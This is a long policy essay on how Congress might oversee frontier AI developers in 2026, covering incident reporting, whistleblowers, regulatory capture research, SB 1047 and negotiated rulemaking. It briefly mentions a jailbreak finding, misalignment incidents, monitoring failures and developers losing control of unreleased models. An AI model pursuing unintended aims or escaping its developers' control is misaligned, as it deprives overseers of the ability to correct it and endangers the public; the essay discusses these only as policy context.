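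The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is better placed than most outsiders to evaluate models, because it can draw on both a developer's cooperation and the government's classified knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let its predecessor test models before release. The center needs no such agreement to examine models that anyone can download, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it examined in 2025. But no statute lets it demand an unreleased model, and it answers to the Secretary of Commerce.

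Congress may not learn what the executive branch knows. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security concern that it did not disclose. Officials later described the concern as a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026) complained in a letter that the department and Anthropic then spent eighteen days negotiating a solution out of public view. GAO has a right to see agency records and could report to Congress on what the department had found.

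In May, Anthropic showed members of the House Committee on Homeland Security a live demonstration of Mythos finding software vulnerabilities. A demonstration teaches members more about hacking than a written summary would, but the company chooses what to show. According to an article on Rep. Min's website, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives and academics on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", where members' concerns ranged from lethal military force to the war with Iran and the climate. A discussion that broad is unlikely to cover a company's test results.

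Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps because they know which questions to ask, but they also take the largest personal risk. In October, House Democrats asked OpenAI why it had fired three safety researchers after reportedly checking their phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages with a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the firings. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Constantin reports that the lawmakers want Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. A promise would help less than a law. Federal whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a careless test may be legal. The June House draft included a whistleblower section that would have addressed this, but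 the FRONTIER Act omits it.

### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own experts on subjects like this at the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1974 and produced about 750 studies on topics from missile defense to genetic engineering. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended its funding of about $22 million a year. Republicans wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own budget first, and critics thought the office was slow and its work was available elsewhere.

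Congress lost more than the office's staff of scientists. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office, which made it harder for either side to dismiss a study as the other's propaganda. The law let the board issue subpoenas. For its major studies, the office also assembled a panel of outside advisers, often including people from the industry concerned. They criticized drafts, but the office wrote the report and took full responsibility for it. Congress got companies' knowledge by consulting them, without giving them control of the text.

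Several bodies now do parts of the former Office of Technology Assessment's job. GAO began assessing technologies in 2002 and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service explains issues and bills, but it can't compel companies to provide information. Private programs such as TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices temporarily, usually to serve one member or committee. None of these has the old office's combination of technical staff, a bipartisan board and subpoena power.

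Even so, bringing the office back would not solve the problem by itself, because its larger studies often took a year or more and developers now release new models every few months. The office would be more useful for slower-moving questions, such as whether auditors can stay independent of the companies that pay them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, notes that GAO would report on that question every year under the bill.

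### A request for incident reports within 48 hours

On October 28, 2026, the senior Democrats on the House committees that handle AI, including Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, wrote to five leading frontier developers, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. They asked the companies to tell Congress within 48 hours about safety incidents and cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

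None of the five appears to have answered publicly by early December. They may have replied in private, but the lawmakers who sent the letter were in the minority and could not compel an answer. Congress has often relied on such requests. In December 2025, four senators from both parties wrote to eight companies to demand better disclosure of the risks of chatbots, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). Trahan objected to voluntary arrangements, saying "we can't run AI safety on the honor system," according to CFO Dive.

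*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will gain the power to subpoena on January 3, so they will no longer have to rely only on what companies volunteer. Companies' lawyers are already preparing. National Law Review advises AI companies to catalog their incidents, review which documents they keep, and make sure their public statements about safety match internal records. If companies follow this advice, the prospect of a subpoena will improve their record-keeping before any committee issues one.

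A subpoena would have worked better than Casar's letter for finding the warnings at OpenAI, because a committee could have demanded every message in which staff raised concerns about monitoring. Lying to an authorized committee investigation is also a crime, whereas a company that gives a partial answer to a letter from individual members faces much less legal risk.

A subpoena can obtain documents that already exist, but only a statute can create a lasting duty to report future incidents within 48 hours. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to President Trump, decides whether to prosecute. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoena may take years.

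The 48-hour deadline runs from when the company detects an incident, according to National Law Review's description of the request. Anthropic could have met it and still told Congress about its three incidents months after they happened, because it had not noticed them sooner. A reporting rule therefore needs to come with a rule on monitoring. Otherwise a company that watches its models carefully will report more incidents, and look worse, than one that doesn't.

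Several bills would make disclosure compulsory. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Moran, 2026), from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report completed incidents and near misses, including serious dangers avoided only by luck, for instance because the user did not intend harm. Companies would have up to seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. This timeline is slower than the one the House Democrats asked for, but companies would have to comply.

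Moran also supports the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, those records would include a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Preserving evidence gets less attention than the reporting deadline, but investigators can do little with a prompt report if the company has since deleted the logs.

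Requiring disclosure can also make companies more guarded. Their lawyers may disclose only what the statute lists, and engineers may hesitate to write down doubts that could end up in a government file. Aviation regulators partly solved this problem in the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Congress could do something similar for AI by requiring reports of serious incidents and protecting companies that volunteer information about lesser ones.

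### Whether a part in the drafting makes companies more open

The aviation system encourages people to disclose by protecting them from punishment, and pilots get no say over the wording of the rules in return. This weakens the claim that developers will reveal more if they help write the law, since lawmakers can offer confidentiality or limited immunity and still write the law themselves.

Developers' disclosures in 2026 give little support to the claim that a role in drafting would lead them to share more with lawmakers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine the breach, and Anthropic disclosed its three incidents nine days after OpenAI admitted its own. Neither company shared this information in exchange for a role in drafting. OpenAI was the developer most supportive of the Senate negotiations in September, yet House Democrats still had to cite a newspaper for the OpenAI staff's warnings.

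That is one company over a few months, and participation may work better in a long relationship where staff and engineers learn to trust each other. But negotiating over text also gives a company a reason to withhold information, since admitting that its monitoring failed would strengthen the case for the strict clause it is trying to soften. This conflict is milder when a committee only asks questions, because the company isn't bargaining over specific wording at the same time.

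### Whether company input makes rules workable

The claim about workability has better evidence. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, effective immediately. According to the Office of Sen. Gillibrand, the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included.

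Anyone at Anthropic who ran its accounts could have warned the department. The department needed to ask only one question before issuing the order, and it could still have kept full control of the wording. Companies find most problems of this kind when they read a draft, as Obernolte and Trahan let them do in June.

A company's proposal can also be hard to carry out. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in 2026. According to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the duties in the blueprint have to be carried out in sequence, and the most important ones, including evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits, depend on earlier steps that OpenAI had not stated. A developer knows its own systems well, but it has no special knowledge of how to build a government program that must treat several competitors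 alike.

A developer may call a rule "workable" because the drafters understood the company's engineering, or because the rule requires very little. Lawmakers can tell which only if they have someone else to ask, such as an evaluator who has run the same tests.

The case for joint drafting is strongest for test procedures. Engineers who have spent months trying to get a model to reveal a dangerous ability know many details that affect the result, such as how long to let it work and which tools to give it. They might find it easier to write a procedure than to answer questions until a congressional aide could write one. But such a procedure belongs in a technical standard rather than a statute, and people from METR or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could help write it. Lawmakers don't need an engineer's skill to decide which companies a law covers, how large the fines are or whether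 states may go further. Developers can supply useful facts on those questions, but they have no expertise that would justify having them draft the provisions, and they have a lot of money at stake.

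## Do companies that help to write rules bend them in their own favour?

When federal agencies write regulations, businesses often seem to get changes that suit them. Congress hasn't yet passed an AI safety law, so nobody can say whether AI developers have shaped one in the same way. The case against letting them draft it therefore rests mostly on research into other industries and on the developers' record of asking for rules and then opposing them.

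Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions must hold, so it isn't capture when a company gets an impossible deadline in a bill corrected, or when a bad law passes that no company wanted. But it is hard to agree on what the public interest requires. The policy experts in their 17 interviews named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to giving companies legal certainty.

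### Stigler's theory

The best-known argument that companies bend rules in their own favour comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

Stigler's reasoning starts from the government's power to coerce people, which no company has. An industry can use that power to obtain cash, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer keeping rivals out to receiving cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Voters rarely object because each of them loses too little to follow the matter, while a few firms have a lot at stake.

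Stigler's own evidence was thin. He showed that in the early 1930s states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railroad hauls were short and trucks therefore competed most directly with trains. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, suggest that safety could explain the pattern, because states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They also note that many consumer and environmental rules became law over industry's opposition, which is hard to reconcile with Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" serves industry.

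Applied to AI, the theory predicts that leading developers will ask for licenses and other requirements that newcomers can't meet. Most of the experts that Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that companies would get weak rules or none.

### Choosing what the rules are about

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said AI companies influence policy through agenda-setting, making it the most commonly named method. They described companies telling officials that regulation would let China win the AI race, or that more safety means less innovation. Companies can also keep the discussion on technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using statistics that only the military can produce.

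A company's own safety policy can also become the starting point for the law. Some of the experts thought this had begun to happen with voluntary commitments, such as those developers made to the White House in 2023. Legislators who start from such commitments may never consider what the commitments leave out.

The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before most of the bills that Congress is now considering. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of possible methods before asking which ones mattered. The counts therefore measure how many informed outsiders considered a method important, not how well it worked. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy.

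Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for the same kind of behavior in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances of 27 methods, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They don't claim to measure how much capture occurs, and their counts shouldn't be read that way because the results varied with how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search.

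Companies don't fully control the agenda. Congress turned to frontier safety in September 2026 because of a break-in and a resignation that OpenAI and Anthropic would surely have preferred to avoid.

### Supplying text to busy offices

A legislator usually cares about more issues than her staff can handle. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists pick legislators who already share their goals and give them research, political intelligence and labor, rather than buying votes or changing minds. With this help, the legislator can do more work on the issue, and does. The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them.

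In this account, the results can be lopsided even though nobody behaves corruptly. In Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), the writer Matt Yglesias summarizes how the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig developed the point. Legislators end up spending more time on the parts of their agenda that wealthy interests share, because only some causes come with free help. A senator might care equally about a national standard and about protecting whistleblowers. If companies send her drafts on the standard and nobody sends any on whistleblowers, she will probably make faster progress on the standard.

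The clearest documented case comes from banking. In May 2013, Eric Lipton and Ben Protess of The New York Times obtained emails showing how Citigroup's lobbyists had helped with a House bill on derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The bill would have loosened a rule, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, that made banks move some of this trading out of units with federal deposit insurance. More than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Legislators copied two crucial paragraphs, changing two words to make them plural. Congress enacted similar language in a spending bill in December 2014.

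The emails showed who wrote the words, which outsiders can rarely find out. The change was not necessarily bad policy. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had also doubted that the original rule made banks safer. But when the committee approved the bill, few voters could have known that a bank had written much of it.

Advocacy groups supply text as well. Three nonprofits formally sponsored SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier AI safety bill, and outside sponsors in California commonly help write and promote bills. Lawmakers could depend less on any of these groups by hiring more staff. Excluding companies would leave lawmakers just as short of help and more reliant on the remaining groups.

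### Controlling what officials know

Companies can withhold facts, as OpenAI did with its warnings about monitoring, or release only flattering ones. In theory they can also send officials more technical material than anyone has time to check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on 2,664 substantive comments about AI that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others sent to ten federal agencies.

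Companies cited less evidence than most other organizations. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. When companies cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, though this is based on only 117 citations.

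Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not gain control through information by public comments alone. They add that the companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" seem inconsistent with their own comments and may serve to delay regulation. But counting citations does not capture evidence such as a developer's description of an unpublished test result, which officials may find more useful than fifty journal articles. Companies can also give officials their most persuasive material privately and submit weaker material to the public docket.

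Haste makes this problem worse, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). When lawmakers know they don't understand a technology, they turn to the dominant firms, which have the expertise but also an interest in the outcome. Delay can suit those firms equally well, because they operate without rules in the meantime. The practical answer is for Congress to find other experts before a crisis forces it to act within weeks.

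### Trading weak federal rules for strong state ones

Preemption becomes a route to capture when companies accept a few new federal duties and shed more demanding state ones.

The ten-year moratorium that the House Energy and Commerce Committee passed in May 2025 was the plainest case, since it would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal safety duties in their place. At a hearing (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*), Lori Trahan called it an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry". Jay Obernolte replied that nobody wanted the ban to last ten years and that it would motivate everyone to negotiate. But companies already free of state laws would have less reason to accept a federal one.

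Much of what states would have lost if Congress had blocked their AI laws had little to do with frontier models. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) describes state limits on the use of AI in political advertising and in insurers' decisions on health claims.

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to override certain state laws temporarily, so that companies face one predictable standard while Congress prepares a lasting framework. This is a serious argument, but the value of a temporary override depends on how likely Congress is to pass the framework. A letter published by Check My Ads opposed the Great American AI Act and called on Congress to offer "far stronger protections" before displacing any state law.

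Lawmakers can assess a proposal to replace state laws with federal rules by comparing the duties each imposes on each subject. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires outside safety auditors, according to the California State Senate. If a federal bill replaced it with an equally strict audit, the public would lose little protection. If the federal audit were weaker, or if the bill also canceled laws on unrelated subjects, companies would gain and the public would be less protected.

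### How often business gets its way with agencies

The best data on business influence come from agencies, because they publish the proposed rule, the comments they received on it, and the final rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

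Later work found a similar pattern at the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget reviews major rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules. They found that a rule was more likely to change during review when only business groups lobbied, but found no such effect when only public interest groups did.

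Interest groups also seem to have less influence on regulations when Congress is watching. Susan Webb Yackee found this in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments. Congress is paying close attention to AI now, but under the July FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department would settle important details in the months after the law passed. If members have moved on by then, the companies will face less resistance.

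More recent evidence is less clear. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also report that studies using computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules find at best a weak link between the two. Even where a rule moves towards what business wanted, the agency may have changed it because the comment was right.

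None of this research covers how Congress writes statutes, where companies could have more or less influence. Legislators answer to voters, which may make them more resistant to companies than agency officials are. But legislators don't have to publish the suggestions they receive or explain why they accepted them, so a researcher could not repeat these studies on a bill.

### Whether companies stood by what they asked for

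A company's response to a specific bill is a better test than its support for regulation in general. California's SB 1047 was the first such test for the leading developers. The bill would have required any developer that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

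OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would let a state enforce much of what they had already promised to do. Three months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, all three had promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within limits they had set.

OpenAI said that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. This was compatible with Sam Altman's request to senators in May 2023 for a federal agency to license the most capable models. But in May 2025 he contradicted that request, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the country's lead in AI. By September 2026, OpenAI supported Senate talks on a bill that might let the government block a release. Altman may have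 changed his mind as the evidence changed. But the company's position also followed the political mood, and it opposed mandatory approval when Congress was least likely to impose it.

Anthropic acted differently, though it did not fully support SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked for amendments to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and limit the state's power to punish a company before any harm had happened. It argued that the science was too young for officials to prescribe the right precautions. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, made several of these changes in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

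This is a rare case in which outsiders can see a developer's requests, the changes that followed and the company's final position. Anthropic weakened the bill's enforcement, and critics of company influence can fairly count that against the company. It then moved closer to supporting the bill, while rivals that wanted no bill kept opposing it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

Anthropic's pledge to pause is a harder test, because no legislator was involved. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the company promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed that promise in February 2026, and under the new version it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would continue and the world might end up less safe.

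The argument is reasonable, and any company that had made the pledge would have faced the same pressure from competitors. It is also a good argument for a law, which would hold competitors to the same rule. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with that argument. Removing the pledge also exposed the weakness of audits that only check a company against its own framework, since Anthropic could have passed one both before and after the change.

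Wei and colleagues also note press reports that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. When a company endorses "smart regulation", legislators could ask for a written list of the clauses it would accept, then publish the list.

### The demand that government set the standards

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by government. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, they wrote that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They pointed to the companies' record, arguing that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. In their view, when openness is voluntary, companies decide how far it goes.

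The signers came from different political camps. They included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The individual signers included Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

They did not ask Congress to stop consulting companies, so a committee could question developers every week and still meet their demand on standards, provided that officials decided what the standards required. It would be harder to say whether an agency met the demand if it adopted a standard written by an industry body, because the government would have formally set the rule but companies would have chosen most of its words.

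Three replies to the coalition's position deserve weight. The first is that companies disagree, so no single industry view can take over. The debate over SB 1047 supports this, since Anthropic and Musk were on one side and OpenAI, Google and Meta were on the other. But this disagreement helps lawmakers only if they hear it. Trade associations exist to produce an apparent industry consensus, which an expert at a technical research organization told Wei and colleagues was "by far the biggest channel of influence".

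Another reply is that some developers want binding rules. They may mean it, and their support can help a bill to pass. A former congressional staffer in the same interviews suggested that a large company may support such rules out of self-interest, because a law requiring what it already does would add nothing to its own spending while forcing its competitors to catch up. The public could still gain if the company's existing practice is good, but it would lose if that practice became the most the law would ever require.

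The third reply is that companies shut out of formal talks will continue to lobby less visibly. Hall and Deardorff's theory supports this, since lobbyists can work through sympathetic legislators without joining formal talks. The executive branch already deals with developers privately. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates complained that the administration was keeping its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models confidential and asked President Trump to publish it.

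However, a company with a public role in drafting the rules can keep lobbying in private, and the research above contains no evidence that it would stop. Congress could address this hidden influence by requiring committees to publish the text that companies send them, whether or not any company has a formal role in the drafting.

Congress would still face pressure from interest groups if it excluded AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists many groups that AI threatens economically, including lawyers, media companies and the health care industry, and that might try to sway a regulator. Haeder and Yackee found that business did best when it lobbied alone, so making sure that well-informed opponents are present seems a more practical way for a committee to protect itself than excluding companies.

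### Small firms and open models

Critics also argue that safety rules protect large developers from small ones, even if nobody intends it, because compliance has fixed costs. A $5 million audit would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $5 billion in revenue and 10 percent at one with $50 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that medicines are safe far more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks closed after Congress tightened financial rules in 2010. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

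Republicans and investors often make this argument about AI. At the May 2025 hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that costly and contradictory rules would end up "decimating little tech innovators".

Large firms don't seem to have pursued this advantage very hard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* opposes a central AI regulator, yet describes the technology industry as unlikely to lobby for barriers against competitors. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised the subject. One thought rules hardly mattered as a barrier when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Another thought developers had not yet made enough money from their products to want protection, which was more plausible in early 2024 than it is now.

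Companies can also fight rules they dislike by calling them regulatory capture. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses that term for this tactic. When opponents say a rule would hurt small firms, a legislator can check whether they are sincere by offering to exempt those firms, since anyone who still objects has another reason.

Most frontier safety bills already contain such an exemption. The three measures below require a safety plan only from developers that meet both a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a financial test.

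| Measure | Financial test |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Training the model cost more than $100 million |
| SB 53 (California law since 2025) | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |

With these tests in place, most of the charge does not apply to ordinary startups. A ten-person company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model will not come close to meeting any of them. The burden could fall on firms that are rich enough to train a frontier model but much smaller than the leaders, though a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit.

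The exemption leaves a gap in safety. A laboratory with generous investors and no product could spend $3 billion on a model and have no revenue. SB 1047 would have covered it, but it would not count as a large developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Its lack of revenue would not make its model any less dangerous. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed at the most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as risky. Thresholds also attract lobbying because they determine which models a law covers. One of Wei's interviewees described companies trying to raise the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

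Thresholds give less protection to small firms that build on open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and change them. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If the law holds it responsible for what others do with those copies, it may stop publishing weights, and exempt small firms would lose the models they build on. This was a central complaint against SB 1047. Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on modifying a model responsible for the result.

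Those changes reduced the problem but did not remove it. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer cannot withdraw that ability after publishing the model's weights. A rule that prevents publication will restrict open release whether or not a competitor benefits. Legislators have to decide whether the danger is great enough to justify that restriction. They should be equally wary of advice on that question from companies that sell closed models and companies whose business depends on open ones.

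The objection that companies will use the rules to limit competition is stronger against agreements among developers than against audits or incident reports. If the leading companies obtain an antitrust waiver and jointly limit how fast their models improve, they will be restricting output together, as a cartel does. They might have excellent safety reasons, but they could also set limits that preserve their lead, or press the government to impose the same limits on newcomers who had no say in them. A waiver would make this harder if it required a public regulator to approve each agreement and expired unless Congress renewed it.

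## What happened where regulated companies had a formal part in writing the rules?

Governments have sometimes given companies a formal part in writing the rules that would govern them. Four cases cover most of the forms this could take for frontier AI: a committee that negotiates a regulation, an industry body that writes technical standards, a commission that drafts bills, and a code that independent experts write with companies' advice. Companies did not make the final decision in any of these cases. They helped produce usable rules, but in the standards and commission cases, some of the measures that would have cost them most came late or not at all.

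| Case | Who wrote the text | Who could refuse it | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rulemaking | A committee of companies, other groups and agency staff | Usually any member; the agency could also write its own rule | 835 days on average | 35 federal regulations by the end of 1996 |
| Electric grid standards | An industry-based body | The industry, by vote, and a federal regulator | 19 months from the law to the first approvals | 83 mandatory standards at first |
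| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | Legislators, officials and private members | Congress | Almost two and a half years from the commission's creation to the main law | 27 provisions in the defense act for 2021 |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | Each company for itself; EU authorities for the whole code | Just over nine months | A voluntary code that most leading Western developers signed |

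### Bargaining over a regulation

Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, a federal agency that wants to negotiate a regulation announces plans to form a committee, and anyone the rule might significantly affect can apply to join. Companies, trade associations, citizen groups and agency staff then negotiate in meetings that the public may attend. Consensus requires unanimity unless they all agree to a looser test. If they reach it, the agency typically publishes their text as its proposed rule, and the ordinary comment period follows. Otherwise, the agency writes the rule itself.

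A company on the committee can therefore block a consensus but not the regulation. It can also sue afterwards, and under the act, judges may not give a negotiated rule more deference than any other rule.

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking mainly expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, looked for both in every federal negotiation from 1983 to 1996. Of the 67 negotiations that agencies had announced, 35 had produced a final rule, 19 were still pending, and agencies had abandoned the other 13. The 35 rules were less than 0.1 percent of all final rules issued in those years.

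The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had completed 12 negotiated rules, more than any other agency. They took 2.8 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for a group of the agency's more substantial rules. The Clinton administration cited an earlier study's finding that negotiation saved eleven months, but that study covered only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick. Negotiation also took far more of the participants' working hours.

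Companies or other groups challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court. Coglianese checked the dockets and found that 26 percent of all EPA rules were challenged, and 35 percent of significant rules under two major environmental laws. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that the overall figure was 80 percent, which made negotiation seem to reduce lawsuits. But 12 rules are a small sample, and at the 35 percent rate about four of them would have been challenged instead of six.

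The EPA's 1994 rule on cleaner gasoline was one of the six. Car makers, oil companies, renewable fuel producers and environmental groups had negotiated an agreement that one trade publication called "nearly litigation-proof". Within ten days of the final rule, Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute, which had represented the oil industry on the committee, sued over the publication of refiners' data. Tank-truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, then sued because the rule made them liable if the fuel they carried failed the standard.

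### Why participants liked it better than the figures suggest

Surveys of participants are much more favorable. For *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), Kerwin and Langbein interviewed more than 100 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations. They later put the same questions to participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that 62 percent of the negotiators had learned something new about the technology, issues or other parties' positions, compared with 17 percent of participants in the ordinary process. The negotiators were also more satisfied with the final rule, even after the researchers controlled for how much each thought their own organization had gained.

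Kerwin and Langbein's findings differ from Coglianese's mainly because the researchers measured different things. Coglianese counted the days each rule took and the lawsuits that followed, while Kerwin and Langbein asked participants what they thought of the process. Their findings on lawsuits are fairly close to his, since they found about the same litigation rate for negotiated and ordinary rules.

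Researchers disagree more about whether negotiation saves time. Philip Harter, a lawyer who played a leading part in developing negotiated rulemaking, argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as finished. Harter calculated that negotiation sped up EPA rulemaking by about 32 percent. He also argued that no one had gone to court to challenge a rule that matched the committee's consensus. Coglianese replied that outsiders had challenged terms the negotiators found acceptable, and cited the tank-truck case.

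Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that a rule is good. A company that negotiates a lenient rule will be pleased with it, and the people the rule fails to protect won't be in the survey. Coglianese argues in *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success* that high satisfaction can even be a sign of worse policy. The favorable evidence also comes from people close to the process. Langbein was reviewing her own survey, and the EPA, which had run the negotiations, helped pay for the review.

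Some of her findings are less favorable to negotiation. Large companies spent an average of $432,000 on research for a negotiation and state governments $2,260, though costs varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Forty-one percent of environmental representatives thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8 percent of general business representatives. Freeman and Langbein point out that the ordinary process had a similar gap. But Langbein later found, in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (2002), that negotiated rules may have more unequal outcomes than ordinary ones.

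The surveys also bear on the claim that companies become more open when they help write rules. The negotiators learned a lot, mostly from each other. But when they lacked information they needed, the most common explanation, at 31 percent, was that someone had it and didn't share it.

Time is the biggest obstacle to negotiating rules for frontier AI. The July FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days for each main regulation. Only one of the 35 negotiated rules took less time than that, and it dealt with drawbridges over the Chicago River. Congress would have to give the department more time, or the department would have to use negotiation only for later and narrower rules.

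Negotiation might work better for narrower rules. Participants in EPA negotiations more often described the issues as compliance and implementation, while those in ordinary rulemakings more often mentioned how strict the standard should be. A committee could usefully work out, for example, what an incident report must contain. So few companies train frontier models that all of them could have seats, but startups that build on those models could easily end up in the same position as the tank-truck companies.

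### Standards for the electric grid

In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that power companies had broken voluntary reliability standards that their own industry had written. Congress responded in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 by making such standards mandatory, but it let the industry keep writing them.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the electric grid. Engineers, mostly from power companies, draft a standard. A pool of voters from different parts of the industry, large customers and government bodies must then approve it by a two-thirds weighted majority. *16 USC 824o* requires public comment, openness and a "balance of interests" in this work. After the vote, NERC's independent board sends the standard to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

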